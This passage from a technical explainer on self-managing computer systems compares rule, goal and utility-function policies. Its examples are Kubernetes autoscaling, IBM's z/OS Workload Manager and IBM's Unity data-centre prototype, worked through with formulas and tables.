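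This protects the operator from a loop, but it makes each rule a less reliable guide to what will happen. Besides matching conditions to actions, the engine now uses a small model of the system to override the operator's rules. Microsoft acknowledges that when Azure's autoscaler skips a removal, autoscaling can appear not to be working. The activity log records the reason. In one sample entry, the rule would have cut a group from six instances to one, but the autoscaler cut it to four.

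### Recent studies of faulty configurations

Several recent studies examine mistakes in the files that operators write for Kubernetes, an open-source system for running applications on groups of machines. *Configuration Defects in Kubernetes* (2025) analyses 719 defects from 185 open-source repositories and sorts them into 15 categories. The researchers also used these findings to build a checking tool, and developers confirmed 26 defects it found. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026) reports 14,375 distinct misconfigurations, counting each one once even if several scanning tools detected it.

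In that larger study, the seriousness of a mistake depended on where it occurred. Leaving out a probe (an automatic check on whether a program is working) might only make an autoscaler less efficient, but the same omission in the application's settings could make the service unavailable. Both studies cover Kubernetes settings in general, so their totals do not measure how often scaling rules go wrong. They also count individual defects, so they do not show how often correct settings interfere with one another.

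*Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for finding interference between controllers. In Kubernetes, the number of running copies of a program depends on events such as machine failures and on several controllers, which are separate pieces of management software. These include a deployment controller, an autoscaler, a scheduler that assigns copies to machines and a "descheduler" that can move them off again. The tool searches the possible sequences of controller actions and events for one that breaks a requirement set by the operator.

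Liu and colleagues modelled six controllers and wrote seven checks for oscillation and other problems. They found two previously unknown issues in the source code of Kubernetes controllers. This kind of search can find loops that comparing rules would miss, but only if the model includes whatever causes them. To keep the search manageable, the researchers left details such as error handling and retries out of the model.

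Correct rules can still fail when a fault elsewhere distorts the measurements. In the earlier server example, a failing disk could push the response time above 80 milliseconds with no rise in demand. The manager would then keep adding servers that do not help, up to whatever maximum the operator has set. *Quantifying Autoscaler Vulnerabilities* (2026) simulates common cloud failures under different scaling methods. In its simulations, instances designed for heavy computation were more likely than others to make the autoscaler add capacity unnecessarily. The researchers recommend checking several measurements before scaling, so that the autoscaler can tell a fault from a real increase in work, and using different thresholds for adding and removing capacity.

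## Goal policies: required states and targets

When an operator sets a target level, as AWS recommends for many measurements, the manager determines how many servers to add, so the operator does not have to specify a number for each threshold. The manager can do this by searching a system model, by feedback control or by planning.

### From a required state to actions

In the earlier service, 120 requests arrive each second, each server can complete 50, and the goal is a response time of 80 milliseconds or less. A manager that searches a model checks each option with the queueing formula before it changes anything. Users never experience the options it rejects, but the formula has to be accurate.

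With feedback control, the manager measures how far the system is from the goal, makes a change that should narrow the gap and measures again. It can work with a crude model because the next measurement exposes any error. However, users get poor service until the gap closes, and a manager that measures before a change takes effect may correct the same problem twice.

Planning is for goals that take several actions in a particular order. To move a server from one application to another, a manager may have to let current requests finish, remove the old application, install the new one and change the network connections. A planner finds such a sequence from a description of what each action requires and what it changes. Kephart pointed out that these descriptions are often incomplete in real systems and that conditions can change while a plan is under way, so the manager has to keep checking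 its progress and replan when something goes wrong.

### Thresholds and targets

"At or below 80 milliseconds" is a threshold, so the manager doesn't need to act while the system meets it. "Keep the processors 60 percent busy" is a target to track, and the manager should correct a deviation in either direction. In the example, four servers are exactly 60 percent busy. Five would be only 48 percent busy, so the manager would remove one. A tracking target therefore helps prevent waste even when cost isn't part of the goal.

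Users care about response time, not how busy the processors are, so the operator has to convert a response-time goal into a utilization target. According to the queueing formula, these servers respond in 50 milliseconds when they are 60 percent busy, 80 milliseconds at 75 percent and 200 milliseconds at 90 percent. If the operator switches to servers that are twice as fast, they can be 87.5 percent busy and still respond in 80 milliseconds. An operator who leaves the target at 60 percent will pay for capacity that the response-time goal does not require.

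### IBM's Workload Manager

IBM had a goal-driven manager in commercial use several years before it launched autonomic computing. A single IBM mainframe runs many kinds of work, including customers' transactions, commands from staff at terminals and long batch jobs. System programmers used to divide the machine's resources among them with low-level controls such as dispatch priority, which determines whose work gets a processor first. IBM's *z/OS concepts* describes this approach as increasingly unmanageable, partly because it was hard to predict what changing a setting would do.

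*Adaptive algorithms for managing a distributed data processing workload* (Aman, Eilert and colleagues, 1997) describes the replacement, Workload Manager. Workload Manager is still part of z/OS, the current mainframe operating system, and IBM's *Abstract for z/OS MVS Planning* introduces the manual for the people who set it up.

The operator sorts the work into service classes and gives each class a goal. A response-time goal can be an average or a percentile, such as completing 90 percent of transactions within half a second. A velocity goal limits the share of its time that work may spend waiting, and is used for work without a useful response time, such as a program that never ends. Discretionary work has no goal and runs on whatever capacity is left.

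Workload Manager calculates velocity from samples that it takes four times a second. IBM (2011) gives the formula:

velocity = 100 × using samples / (using samples + delay samples)

If the samples find a job using a processor 30 times and waiting for one 70 times, its velocity is 30.

Each class with a response-time or velocity goal also has an importance level, from 1 (the highest) to 5. In *z/OS Workload Manager*, Vaupel (2014) gives an example in which online transactions have importance 1. Terminal commands start at importance 3, with a goal of finishing 80 percent of them within one second. A command that uses a set amount of computing drops to importance 5 and a velocity goal of 20. The operator therefore doesn't need to know in advance which commands will take a long time.

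### Choosing which work to help

To compare classes with different goals, Workload Manager calculates a performance index for each. IBM's *Performance Index* defines it as the actual response time divided by the goal or, for velocity, the goal divided by the actual velocity. An index of 1 means that the class is exactly meeting its goal, and anything higher means that it is missing it. Suppose a company has these four classes, with averages for the response-time goals:

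| Service class | Importance | Goal | Actual | Performance index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer orders | 1 | 0.5 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.6 |
| Staff queries | 2 | 1 second | 1.2 seconds | 1.2 |
| Payroll | 3 | velocity 30 | velocity 15 | 2.0 |
| Monthly reports | 4 | velocity 20 | velocity 40 | 0.5 |

Every ten seconds, Workload Manager looks for one class to help. It starts with the classes that are missing their goals and takes the most important first. Here it chooses staff queries, although payroll is much further from its goal.

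It then uses the samples to find out what the queries are waiting for. Suppose the main delay is waiting for a processor, and a higher dispatch priority would eliminate 20 of every 100 samples. Workload Manager would project a 20 percent cut in response time, from 1.2 seconds to 0.96, which would bring the index down to 0.96.

Some other class has to give up processor time. Workload Manager considers donors in roughly the reverse order, so it would look first at the monthly reports, which are beating their goal by the widest margin. If it estimates that their velocity would fall from 40 to 25, their index would rise to 0.8, which still meets their goal, so the exchange is worthwhile. The next candidate would be customer orders, which are the most important work on the machine but are also comfortably meeting their goal.

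If the harm to the donor would outweigh the benefit, Workload Manager tries other donors, then other resources, then another class to help. It also rejects changes that would make very little difference and leaves alone any class with an index of 0.9 or less. After making a change, it waits for the next ten-second interval to measure the effect.

Workload Manager combines feedback with a model that it learns as it runs. For example, it records how often a class has to fetch data from disk at different memory allocations, and uses the resulting curve to estimate the effect of adding memory. Each change only has to be an improvement. Aman and colleagues did not try to find the best possible allocation, which might have taken too much computing.

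The ten-second cycle limits how finely an operator can divide the work. If twelve classes needed help at the same time, the last would wait about two minutes. IBM (2018) recommends having no more than 25 to 35 sets of goals active at once.

### Top importance, lowest priority

Aman and colleagues tested Workload Manager on a mainframe with two processors. The most important work was a set of transactions with a response-time goal of one second, which ran in IMS, an IBM transaction system. The machine also ran transactions in a second system, CICS, and commands from 350 simulated terminal users, most of which had medium importance.

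Workload Manager gave the IMS programs the lowest dispatch priority. Their performance index averaged 0.12, so they were finishing in about an eighth of the time allowed. Aman and colleagues acknowledged that the low priority might seem surprising, but argued that a system programmer would probably have set it higher, which would have slowed the terminal users even though IMS was already beating its goal easily.

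They then started ten large batch jobs, which pushed the total demand for processor time beyond what the machine had. Response times for IMS and the terminal users rose sharply. Workload Manager first raised the priority of IMS, then addressed the terminal users' response times in several steps. The online work again met its goals almost all the time. The less demanding of the two batch classes got almost no processor time until jobs in the other began to finish, about 15 minutes later.

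In the test, the algorithm worked as designed on simulated work, with goals that IBM staff had chosen. The test did not measure how well a human programmer would have done with the same machine. The result for IMS also depends on taking the one-second goal literally. If customers would have noticed the difference between 0.12 and 0.8 seconds, the goal left out something that mattered, and Workload Manager could sacrifice that speed and still meet the goal.

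One question in IBM's 2018 document comes from an operator who fears losing control of the "loved ones", the work that matters most. IBM's main advice is to give this work high importance and goals that reflect its true requirements. It adds that an operator who wants no limit on the service can set very aggressive or even unattainable goals, which make the work less likely to become a donor of resources to other work. The favored work may then take over the machine when demand rises. The operator is also using the goal to set a priority indirectly rather than to state what the work needs.

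Workload Manager has a more direct remedy, a setting called CPU critical, which prevents less important work from getting a higher dispatch priority than the protected class. By using it, the operator in effect adds a rule that limits how the manager may pursue the goals. Vaupel recommends it only as a last resort, since heavy use of such restrictions leaves the system with little flexibility. IBM's *DELAY* describes a report for z/OS operators that has a column marking work protected this way.

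### The Horizontal Pod Autoscaler

Kubernetes has a much simpler goal-driven manager, which only changes how many copies of a program are running. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the documentation for version 1.36, calls these copies replicas. Every 15 seconds, by default, the autoscaler compares a measurement with the operator's target and calculates:

desired replicas = current replicas × (current measurement / target), rounded up

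Suppose four replicas are using 90 percent of their processor allowance and the target is 60 percent. The autoscaler calculates 4 × 90/60 = 6 and starts two more. If the same work divides evenly among six replicas, each will run at 60 percent.

For a measurement that behaves this way, the formula avoids the endless loop that the two scaling rules caused. Four replicas at 90 percent do the same total work as six at 60 percent, so the formula gives six from either starting point. Very small groups also avoid the loop. If one replica is at 70 percent, the formula gives two, and adding the second lowers the average to 35 percent. The formula then gives 2 × 35/60, or 1.17, which rounds up to two, so the number of replicas stays the same.

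Response time does not behave this way. Suppose the operator of the earlier service sets a target of 80 milliseconds. Three servers respond in 100 milliseconds, so the formula gives 3 × 100/80 = 3.75, which rounds up to four. Four servers respond in 50 milliseconds, so it gives 4 × 50/80 = 2.5, which rounds up to three. The autoscaler again alternates between three and four servers, even though the operator has chosen the target that users care about. By default, it removes replicas only down to the highest number it has calculated in the past five minutes, which slows the loop but doesn't end it. Processor use is a less meaningful target, but it suits the formula much better.

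The autoscaler also ignores small deviations. With the default tolerance of 10 percent and a target of 60 percent, it changes nothing while the measurement is between 54 and 66 percent. The tolerance affects more replicas in a large group. In an example from Kubernetes (2025), 50 replicas run at 90 percent with a target of 75 percent, so the autoscaler increases the group to 60 replicas. For 1,000 replicas running at 68 percent with the same target, the formula would give 907, but the autoscaler would keep all 1,000 because the deviation is within the tolerance.

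Operators used to set one tolerance for a whole cluster of machines, but they can now set one for each autoscaler, with separate values for adding and removing replicas. The change suggests that a single value did not suit everyone, but it is not evidence of how well operators choose the targets.

An operator can also set several targets. The autoscaler calculates the number of replicas each one requires and uses the largest. Suppose the processor target requires six replicas, as before, but a target for requests per replica requires nine. The autoscaler runs nine, and processor use falls to 40 percent. The 60 percent target has become an upper limit, because the autoscaler will not remove replicas to raise processor use while the other target requires nine. If one measurement is missing, the autoscaler can still add replicas but will not remove any.

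Finally, the operator sets a minimum and a maximum number of replicas. With a maximum of five, the autoscaler can add only one replica to the original four, which lowers the load on each from 90 percent to 72 percent but still misses the target. The operator can also limit how quickly the number changes, for instance to four replicas a minute. As with CPU critical, these limits restrict the manager's actions in ways the target alone could not express.

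The target can change meaning without anyone editing it. Kubernetes measures processor use as a percentage of what each replica has requested. If a replica requests half a processor, a 60 percent target means 0.3 of a processor. If a developer doubles the request, the same target means 0.6, and the autoscaler will run about half as many replicas for the same work.

### When goals are not enough

A plain goal does not rank acceptable states. The Kubernetes formula avoids this problem by using a single target value. Workload Manager compares classes that are meeting their goals, but it can take resources from a class that is exceeding its goal and give them to other work. An operator who wants to keep the extra speed must set a tighter goal.

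A plain goal also treats all failures as equal. Walsh and colleagues mention two ways that researchers had softened goals: maximizing the probability of meeting them, and minimizing the shortfall. These methods can lead to opposite choices. Suppose the goal is 80 milliseconds or less. One setting gives 70 milliseconds on nine days out of ten and a full second on the tenth, while another gives 90 milliseconds every day. The first is more likely to meet the goal, but its average shortfall is 92 milliseconds, compared with 10 for the second. Somebody has to decide whether frequent small failures or rare large ones matter more, because the original goal doesn't specify this.

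The performance index is a softened goal of the second kind because it measures how far a class is from its goal as a proportion of that goal.

Goals that are each reasonable may also be impossible to meet together. Kephart's example is a database that must answer a certain number of queries a minute and complete a full backup every 24 hours. One part of the manager may conclude that the queries need 25 percent more bandwidth and 10 percent more memory, while another concludes that the backup must start immediately and run at high priority. Because these conclusions are expressed in different terms, it is hard even to tell whether they conflict.

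A common measure such as the performance index shows the conflict, and importance levels offer a way to resolve it, but a strict order of importance can produce bad results. Suppose two services, A and B, each receive 120 requests a second and share a pool of the servers from the earlier example. Each needs four servers to respond within 80 milliseconds, but the pool has only six. If A's goal always comes first because A is more important, A gets four servers and responds in 50 milliseconds. B gets two, which can complete only 100 requests a second, so its queue grows for as long as the demand lasts. If each service had three servers instead, both would respond in 100 milliseconds and miss the goal by 25 percent.

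Most operators would surely prefer the even split. Workload Manager partly guards against the other outcome by weighing the gain to one class against the loss to another. But in some of the cases Vaupel lists, the class receiving help only has to rank above the donor. When classes are equally important, Workload Manager tries to equalize their performance indexes, which in this example would mean three servers each.

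An operator could weight the services differently and still get the even split by asking the manager to minimize the weighted total of the shortfalls. Even if A's shortfall counted ten times as much as B's, the manager would give each service three servers, because favoring A would let B's queue grow without limit. If the pool had a seventh server, the manager would give it to A.

That instruction is already a utility function. Importance levels, by contrast, put A ahead of B without specifying how much B may be delayed to help A. IBM's service policies for WebSphere, a later family of products, also paired goals with importance levels. With this pairing, operators don't have to choose weights, but the manager's designers have to decide how to make the trade-offs.

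### Predicting and correcting the result

A goal makes the intended outcome clear, but how well an operator can predict the manager's actions depends on the system. With the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler, an operator who knows the total load can usually calculate the number of replicas by hand. Workload Manager has far more options, and each choice depends on recent samples from every class, so nobody could realistically work out its actions by hand on a busy mainframe.

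Workload Manager can also manage more than processor time and memory. According to IBM's *z/OS MVS Planning*, it can start additional batch initiators, the programs that run queued jobs, if the operator gives it control of them. It can also pass goals and importance levels to a storage system, which may then slow down disk requests from work that is exceeding its goal.

Workload Manager can hold back work that has a goal to make room for discretionary work, which has none. Vaupel writes that this can happen to a class with an undemanding goal when its performance index is below 0.7, but that there are further conditions IBM does not disclose to customers. An operator can turn this behaviour off for a class by assigning it to a resource group, which is normally used to limit processor use, and leaving the limits blank.

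The consequences of a demanding goal are no easier to foresee. Such a goal delays other work on a mainframe of fixed size, and costs the operator money in a cloud system. If a faulty software update doubles the processor time that each request needs, the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler will roughly double the number of replicas. The service will still meet its target, so the first sign of the fault may be the bill. Operators guard against this mainly by setting a maximum number of replicas.

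When the system misses a goal, the operator has to find out whether the cause is the goal, its importance or the machine. Paice (2021), in *one minute mvs performance work load manager looking at wlm reports*, suggests setting a goal the work can meet on a normal day, or changing the goal's importance for times when the system is short of capacity. Either change may affect other work. Adding processors may not help if the work is waiting for something other than a processor.

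Operators can change goals quickly if they define several policies in advance, with different goals for the same classes, and switch between them. IBM says that switching causes less than a minute of disruption, because Workload Manager discards its history only for the classes whose goals have changed. Switching to a policy that the operator did not define in advance takes longer, because they must first reinstall the whole set of definitions.

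To set a good goal, an operator has to know what the system can achieve at peak load as well as what users will tolerate. One IBM customer based its response-time goals on long-term averages and found that online work consumed the whole machine at busy times. The averages included quiet periods, so the goals were too ambitious for the peaks. IBM advised using the response time that the system had achieved during the heaviest peak.

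Velocity goals depend even more on the machine. On a one-processor machine that is busy 90 percent of the time, a job that is ready to run has a 90 percent chance of waiting. With five processors, each busy 90 percent of the time independently of the others, the chance that all are busy is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. The same job would therefore achieve a higher velocity on the larger machine, and a goal that was demanding before an upgrade could be easy afterwards. IBM tells operators to reconsider velocity goals whenever they change processors, and to prefer response-time goals where possible.

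Both IBM and Paice advise operators to start from what the system can already do when setting goals. This avoids goals that the manager can never meet, but the chosen goals may reflect the system's current capabilities more than its users' needs.

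## Utility-function policies: from stated value to control settings

An operator who writes a utility function puts a value on each level of service, and so decides how far one service may degrade to improve another. The manager then has to turn those values into settings, such as the number of servers an application gets. IBM researchers built a prototype data centre called Unity to show how this could work.

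### The parts of Unity

Unity runs several applications on one pool of identical servers. As Chess, Segal and colleagues explain in *Unity*, each application faces varying demand and has an SLA that sets rewards or penalties for its performance. The researchers' main test application was Trade3, a simulated share-trading website. They usually ran it alongside a batch job, a long computation with no users waiting for a reply.

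Each application has its own autonomic manager, called the application manager. A separate program, the resource arbiter, decides how many servers each application gets. The operator enters utility functions through a web page. A policy repository stores them and notifies the application managers of any change, so the operator can revise a function while the system is running.

*A Multi-Agent Systems Approach to Autonomic Computing* (Tesauro, Chess and colleagues, 2004) gives the utility functions from an early test with three servers. The trading site was worth up to 1,000 points when it responded quickly and nothing when it was slow. The batch job was worth nothing with no servers, 200 points with one, 300 with two and 350 with three.

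### From service to settings

Walsh and colleagues write the operator's function as U(S, D), where S is the service level, such as average response time, and D is the demand, such as requests per second. Each can be a list with one entry per customer group. The function's values may come from the payments and penalties in an SLA, and may also reflect the data centre's reputation. Demand matters if, for example, a contract pays for each request, because fast service then earns more when there are more requests.

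This function has no terms for servers or settings. The system model, S(C, R, D), links it to them by predicting the service level from the control settings C, the resources R and the demand D. The settings might include memory sizes or the share of capacity that each group of customers gets.

The application manager puts the model's prediction into the utility function and searches for the best settings:

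C* = argmax_C U(S(C, R_t, D), D)

R_t is the amount of resource the application has now. C* is the value of C that makes the expression after "argmax_C" as large as possible. The manager repeats the search when demand changes significantly.

Walsh and colleagues illustrated this step with two classes of customer, Gold and Silver, but had not yet implemented it in Unity. In their experiments on the prototype, the control settings stayed fixed and only the number of servers changed. The utility function in the example adds a value for Gold's response time to a value for Silver's. A hypothetical queueing model gives one curve each for 5, 10 and 15 servers, showing the best attainable combinations of the two response times. Along each curve, Gold's service can get faster only if Silver's gets slower.

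A simplified version of the model shows how the manager would choose a point on the curve. Suppose each server completes 10 requests a second, Gold customers send 20 a second and Silver customers send 40. Eight servers can complete 80, which leaves 20 to spare. If the manager gives x of this spare capacity to Gold and the rest to Silver, the queueing formula gives these response times in seconds:

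T_gold = 1/x and T_silver = 1/(20 − x)

Suppose also that the operator sets the utility at 600 − 4T_gold − T_silver, with both times in milliseconds. Each millisecond of delay for Gold then lowers the utility four times as much as one for Silver.

| Spare capacity for Gold | Spare capacity for Silver | Gold response (ms) | Silver response (ms) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
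| 13.3 | 6.7 | 75 | 150 | 150 |
| 16 | 4 | 62.5 | 250 | 100 |

The middle row shows the best possible split. Gold gets only twice as much spare capacity as Silver, despite the four-to-one weighting, because each addition to Gold's share saves less time than the last.

The application manager also has to tell the arbiter what other numbers of servers would be worth. It calculates the resource-level utility, written Û(R), which is the highest value the application could achieve with resources R:

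Û(R) = max_C U(S(C, R, D′), D′)

"Max_C" is the highest value, not the settings that produce it. D′ is the demand the manager forecasts for the period until the next reallocation. The manager uses a forecast because moving a server can take minutes, whereas changing a setting takes seconds. Otherwise, it does the same calculation as before for every possible number of servers.

For the Gold and Silver customers, the best attainable utility is −300 with seven servers, 150 with eight, 300 with nine and 375 with ten. The eighth server is therefore worth 450 points, the ninth 150 and the tenth 75, though the operator entered none of these figures.

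Earlier utility-based systems required people to value resources directly. In 1968, Ivan Sutherland proposed a market in which users would bid for computer time. Walsh and colleagues argued that administrators of an autonomic system should not have to do this, because they care about what their customers experience. Without direct valuation, however, a server's value depends on the model as well as on the operator's function, so an error in either distorts it.

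### Dividing the servers

The arbiter collects a resource-level utility function from every application manager and looks for the division with the highest total:

R* = argmax_R Σᵢ Ûᵢ(Rᵢ), subject to Σᵢ Rᵢ = R̄

Here i stands for an application, Rᵢ for the resources it would receive and R̄ for the total available. R is the list of all allocations, and R* is the best such list. The symbol Σᵢ means "add up over all applications".

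Das, Tesauro and Walsh (2005), in *Model-Based and Model-Free Approaches to Autonomic Resource Allocation*, give the utility functions for a later test with five servers. With T as the average response time in milliseconds, the trading site's function was

U = 200 / (1 + e^((T − 40)/5)) − 100

Utility was close to 100 points for a very fast response, 0 at 40 milliseconds and close to −100 for a slow response. The batch job was worth −20, 8, 34, 58, 80 or 100 points with zero, one, two, three, four or five servers, respectively.

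Suppose that each server can complete 80 trading requests a second and that 150 arrive. The arbiter has these choices:

| Trading servers | Response (ms) | Trading value | Batch servers | Batch value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | queue keeps growing | −100 | 4 | 80 | −20 |
| 2 | 200 | −100 | 3 | 58 | −42 |
| 3 | 33 | 58 | 2 | 34 | 92 |
| 4 | 24 | 93 | 1 | 8 | 101 |
| 5 | 20 | 96 | 0 | −20 | 76 |

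It gives four servers to the trading site and one to the batch job. If demand fell to 100 requests a second, the best division would be three and two.

The table also shows why the arbiter can't simply add servers one at a time until the total stops improving. Moving from one trading server to two lowers the total, because the batch job loses a server and the trading site is still too slow to earn anything. The site starts earning only when it gets a third server.

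Finding the best way to divide several types of resource among many applications can take an impractical amount of computing, but dividing identical servers is much easier. Tesauro (2005), in *Online Resource Allocation Using Decompositional Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a standard method takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of applications times the square of the number of servers. For 20 applications and 100 servers, that is about 200,000 steps, which a computer can complete almost instantly.

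The arbiter needs only the two columns of values to fill in the "Total" column. It needs no information about what the applications do (one answers web requests and the other runs a long calculation) or how either would use another server. An operator can therefore add a different kind of application without changing the arbiter, provided that the new application's manager can supply the same kind of list. If the arbiter did all the optimization itself, somebody would have to give it a model of each new application and keep the models up to date.

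When calculating a full list would take too long, the arbiter can request selected values instead, a method that Boutilier, Das and colleagues explored in *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation*. However, an arbiter that has no information about the applications also can't check whether their values are realistic. If a manager's model overestimates the benefit of another server, the arbiter will take that server from an application that needs it more.

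### Why the values need a common scale

Suppose the batch job's owner doubles all its values, so that two servers are worth 68 points instead of 34. The owner's preferences among numbers of servers stay the same. But at 150 trading requests a second, the highest total is now 126 points, with three trading servers and two batch servers. The batch job has gained a server although the work hasn't changed.

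All the functions therefore have to use the same unit. Money is the obvious choice when the values come from contracts. For an internal application without a contract, somebody has to decide what its performance is worth compared with the income from paying customers.

When IBM moved Unity's methods into commercial software, it had to work with two existing products that used mismatched scales, as Das, Kephart and colleagues describe in *Towards Commercialization of Utility-based Resource Allocation* (2006). WebSphere Extended Deployment managed applications and rated their performance with a utility function. Tivoli Intelligent Orchestrator moved servers between groups and tried to minimize the probability of breaking an SLA. Whalley, Tantawi and colleagues called the two measures "incommensurate" in *Experience with Collaborating Managers* (2006) and wrote a converter.

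The orchestrator normally left a group of servers alone while the group's probability of a breach was between 35 and 65 percent. The converter assigned 65 percent to the point where utility was zero and performance only just met its target. It assigned 35 percent to a point with slightly more servers, and drew a smooth curve through both points.

In a test with a target of 400 milliseconds, the researchers raised the load from 55 simulated clients to 60. The response time exceeded the target, the orchestrator recommended a third server, and adding it brought the response time back down. The conversion worked, but an operator could easily have misread the "65 percent" on the screen as how often an application had broken its SLA, when the figure actually came from the orchestrator's settings.

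Kephart later called the direct exchange of utility values "the clean new way" and the exchange of breach probabilities "the confusing old way". IBM had to introduce the change gradually because the products had different release schedules.

### Two ways to estimate the value of a server

An application manager can give the arbiter useful values only if it can estimate how its application would perform with different numbers of servers. In *Utility-Function-Driven Resource Allocation in Autonomic Systems*, Tesauro, Das and colleagues compared a queueing model with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which choices bring the highest reward. They ran the trading site and the batch job on five servers, with the same pattern of demand for both methods. The arbiter recalculated the server allocation every five seconds.

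The queueing model used the formula from the online shop and continually re-estimated μ, the number of requests a server can complete each second. Rearranging the formula gives

μ = 1/T + λ/R

where T is the measured response time in seconds, λ the number of requests arriving each second and R the number of servers. If three servers handle 120 requests a second with an average response of 25 milliseconds, μ is 40 + 40, or 80. The manager averaged each new estimate with the previous smoothed one, so that a brief disturbance would have less effect. For example, Java programs sometimes pause to clear unused memory. If a pause doubled the response time to 50 milliseconds, the new estimate would be 60, but the smoothed one would fall only to 70.

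The manager then used the formula to predict the response time for each possible number of servers and looked up its utility.

The learning method did not predict response times at all. The manager kept a table with 650 cells, one for each combination of 130 levels of demand and one to five servers. Each cell held an estimate, Q, of the long-run value of having that many servers at that level of demand. Every 2.5 seconds, the manager updated the cell for the current situation:

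change in Q = α × (U + γQ_next − Q)

U is the utility the application has just earned, and Q_next is the value in the cell for the situation that follows. The constant γ was 0.5, so each step into the future counted half as much as the one before. The learning rate α started at 0.2 and fell as the manager returned to the same cell. If a cell contains 100, the application earns 60 points and the next cell contains 90, the new estimate is 60 + 0.5 × 90, or 105. With α at 0.2, the manager raises the cell by a fifth of the difference, to 101.

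To help the learning method, the researchers filled the table with rough starting values that fell steadily as the demand per server rose. They also nudged the estimates towards rising with more servers and falling with more demand. One time in ten, the arbiter divided the servers at random so that the manager could learn about allocations it would otherwise rarely see.

The two methods achieved almost the same average utility. Both did much better than random allocation and the best fixed division, which was three servers for the trading site and two for the batch job. They came reasonably close to a theoretical ceiling of roughly 150 points per decision. The learning method's score reflected the utility lost to its early mistakes and random choices.

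With a second trading site added, learning performed about 1 percent better than the queueing model, a difference that Das and colleagues did not claim was significant. The two methods usually produced the same allocation. When they differed, the queueing model tended to give the trading site slightly more servers.

They differed more in the work they required. According to Tesauro, Rajarshi Das put significant research effort into the queueing model and needed a detailed understanding of the system. Learning required less expertise but took a night of training on the live system. It was practical partly because each application had its own learner. A single learner covering every combination of circumstances for two trading sites would have needed a table of about 211,000 cells and would not have reached most of them in one night.

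The average scores also leave out what happens when an operator changes the utility function. With a queueing model, the manager can apply the new function immediately, because the response times the model predicts do not depend on the utility assigned to them. A learned table contains the old values, and Tesauro and colleagues warned that the manager might have to retrain from scratch. An operator trying to correct a bad policy could then wait hours to see whether the change worked.

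Learning has the advantage over a queueing model when users gradually change their behaviour. The model can become less accurate without anyone noticing, while a manager that keeps learning may be able to adjust.

Tesauro, Jong and colleagues then combined the methods in *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomic Resource Allocation*. In the group's later account of the hybrid, the software learns offline from data it collects while a queueing model controls the system, so users are not affected by the poor decisions it would make early in training.

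### The case for utility functions

*Achieving Self-Management via Utility Functions* (Kephart and Das, 2007) recommended utility functions as a "principled, practical, and general" way to state objectives. Any system with limited resources has to trade one thing against another. The best argument for utility functions is that they state this trade-off openly, so people can discuss and change it, whereas a rule hides it in a threshold.

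Kephart gives an example in which managers saved electricity by moving work onto fewer servers and switching off the rest. The researchers tried three utility functions. Under one, the managers always met the SLAs; under another, they always maximized performance; and under the third, they accepted a 10 percent loss of performance for a 10 percent saving in power. The system could save up to 65 percent of its power without breaking an SLA. The choice of function had a large effect on the results, so the operator could change how the whole system behaved by changing only the utility function.

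A utility function also lets the manager choose when several options meet every goal, or when no option does. Chess and colleagues imagine two applications with simple performance goals, one serving an automated process that gains nothing from a faster reply and the other serving people using a website. If several ways of dividing the servers meet both goals, the owner would prefer the one that is fastest for the website's users. Without utility functions, a programmer would probably have to write special code in the arbiter for this preference. If there are too few servers to meet both goals, the arbiter can use the same utility functions to determine which shortfall does less harm.

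The remaining advantage is that different components can use the same language. A high-level rule or goal may not break down naturally into instructions for each part of a system, but a utility function can sometimes be split into smaller functions that add up to the original. In Unity, for example, each application manager works on its own part of the total.

Adding up the applications' values only works if one application's value does not depend on how well the others perform, which Walsh and colleagues assumed. Suppose a shop runs its product pages and its payment service as separate applications. Fast product pages earn very little while payments are failing, but the arbiter would still count their full value. Unity's arbiter also did not account for any loss of value from moving a server, though there was almost none in the prototype because every server already had all the software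 installed.

The Unity experiments show that the method works, but they are weak evidence that it works better than the alternatives. The 2005 comparison tested it against random and fixed allocations, not well-chosen rules or goals. Faro, a system described in *A House United Within Itself* (Jeon, Wang and colleagues, 2024), offers a tougher test. It divides a fixed group of machines among machine-learning models that answer users' queries.

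The developer of each model supplies only a target, such as answering 99 percent of queries within 720 milliseconds. Faro turns the target into a utility function:

U = min((s/l)^α, 1)

Here s is the target, l is the actual response time at the chosen percentile and α controls how steeply the value falls. With α set to 1, a response time of 1,440 milliseconds against a target of 720 scores 0.5. Under the original goal it would score 0, as would every other miss. Optimization software works poorly on such a flat function because a small improvement doesn't change the score. In one test, the exact version of the problem took 15 seconds to solve and still gave a poor answer, whereas the smoothed version took less than a second.

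In tests of Faro, ten models shared 32 replicas, slightly fewer than the 36 needed to meet every target. Each model could score at most 1, for a total of 10. Faro lost an average of 0.79 points, compared with 2.42 for an equal fixed division. A third method lost 4.83. It used a formula like the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler's, scaling each model separately in proportion to how far it was from its target. When machines are scarce, this method can give one model far from its target so many replicas that the others run short. Faro also reduced the share of queries that missed their targets by a factor of 2.3 to 23 compared with the other methods.

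This is much better evidence for weighing all the applications together, since every method had the same targets to meet. It is weaker evidence about utility functions as a way for people to express what they want. Faro's curve slopes because a slope helps the software find an answer, not because a developer said that a reply after 1,440 milliseconds was worth half as much as one on time.

The operator's main choice in Faro is how to combine the scores. One option maximizes their total, giving high-priority models extra weight. Another minimizes the gap between the best and worst scores, although on its own this goal could be fully met even if every model were equally slow. Other options mix the two or add penalties for rejected queries. Choosing one of these options is far easier than drawing a utility curve, which Chess and colleagues thought a typical user should probably not have to do.

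## How far a utility function shows what the system will do

An operator cannot predict from the utility function alone how many servers the manager will run, because that also depends on the system model and current demand. A manager that works as designed can therefore surprise the person who wrote its policy. One early Unity experiment includes a decision that few operators would have predicted.

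### Three servers in 575 seconds

Walsh and colleagues recorded Unity for 575 seconds as it divided three servers between the trading site and the batch job. The site was again worth up to 1,000 points, and its value dropped sharply when the response time passed about 30 milliseconds. The researchers changed the demand on the site every five seconds or so, to imitate the bursts of real web traffic. The arbiter moved the servers as follows:

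| Stage of the run | Trading servers | Batch servers |
|---|---|---|
| Demand is low | 1 | 2 |
| Demand rises | 2 | 1 |
| Demand peaks | 0 | 3 |
| Demand falls from its peak | 3 | 0 |
| Demand is low again | 1 | 2 |

The third row looks like a malfunction because the more valuable application has no servers when it is busiest. Anyone who had watched the first two stages would have expected the site to get all three.

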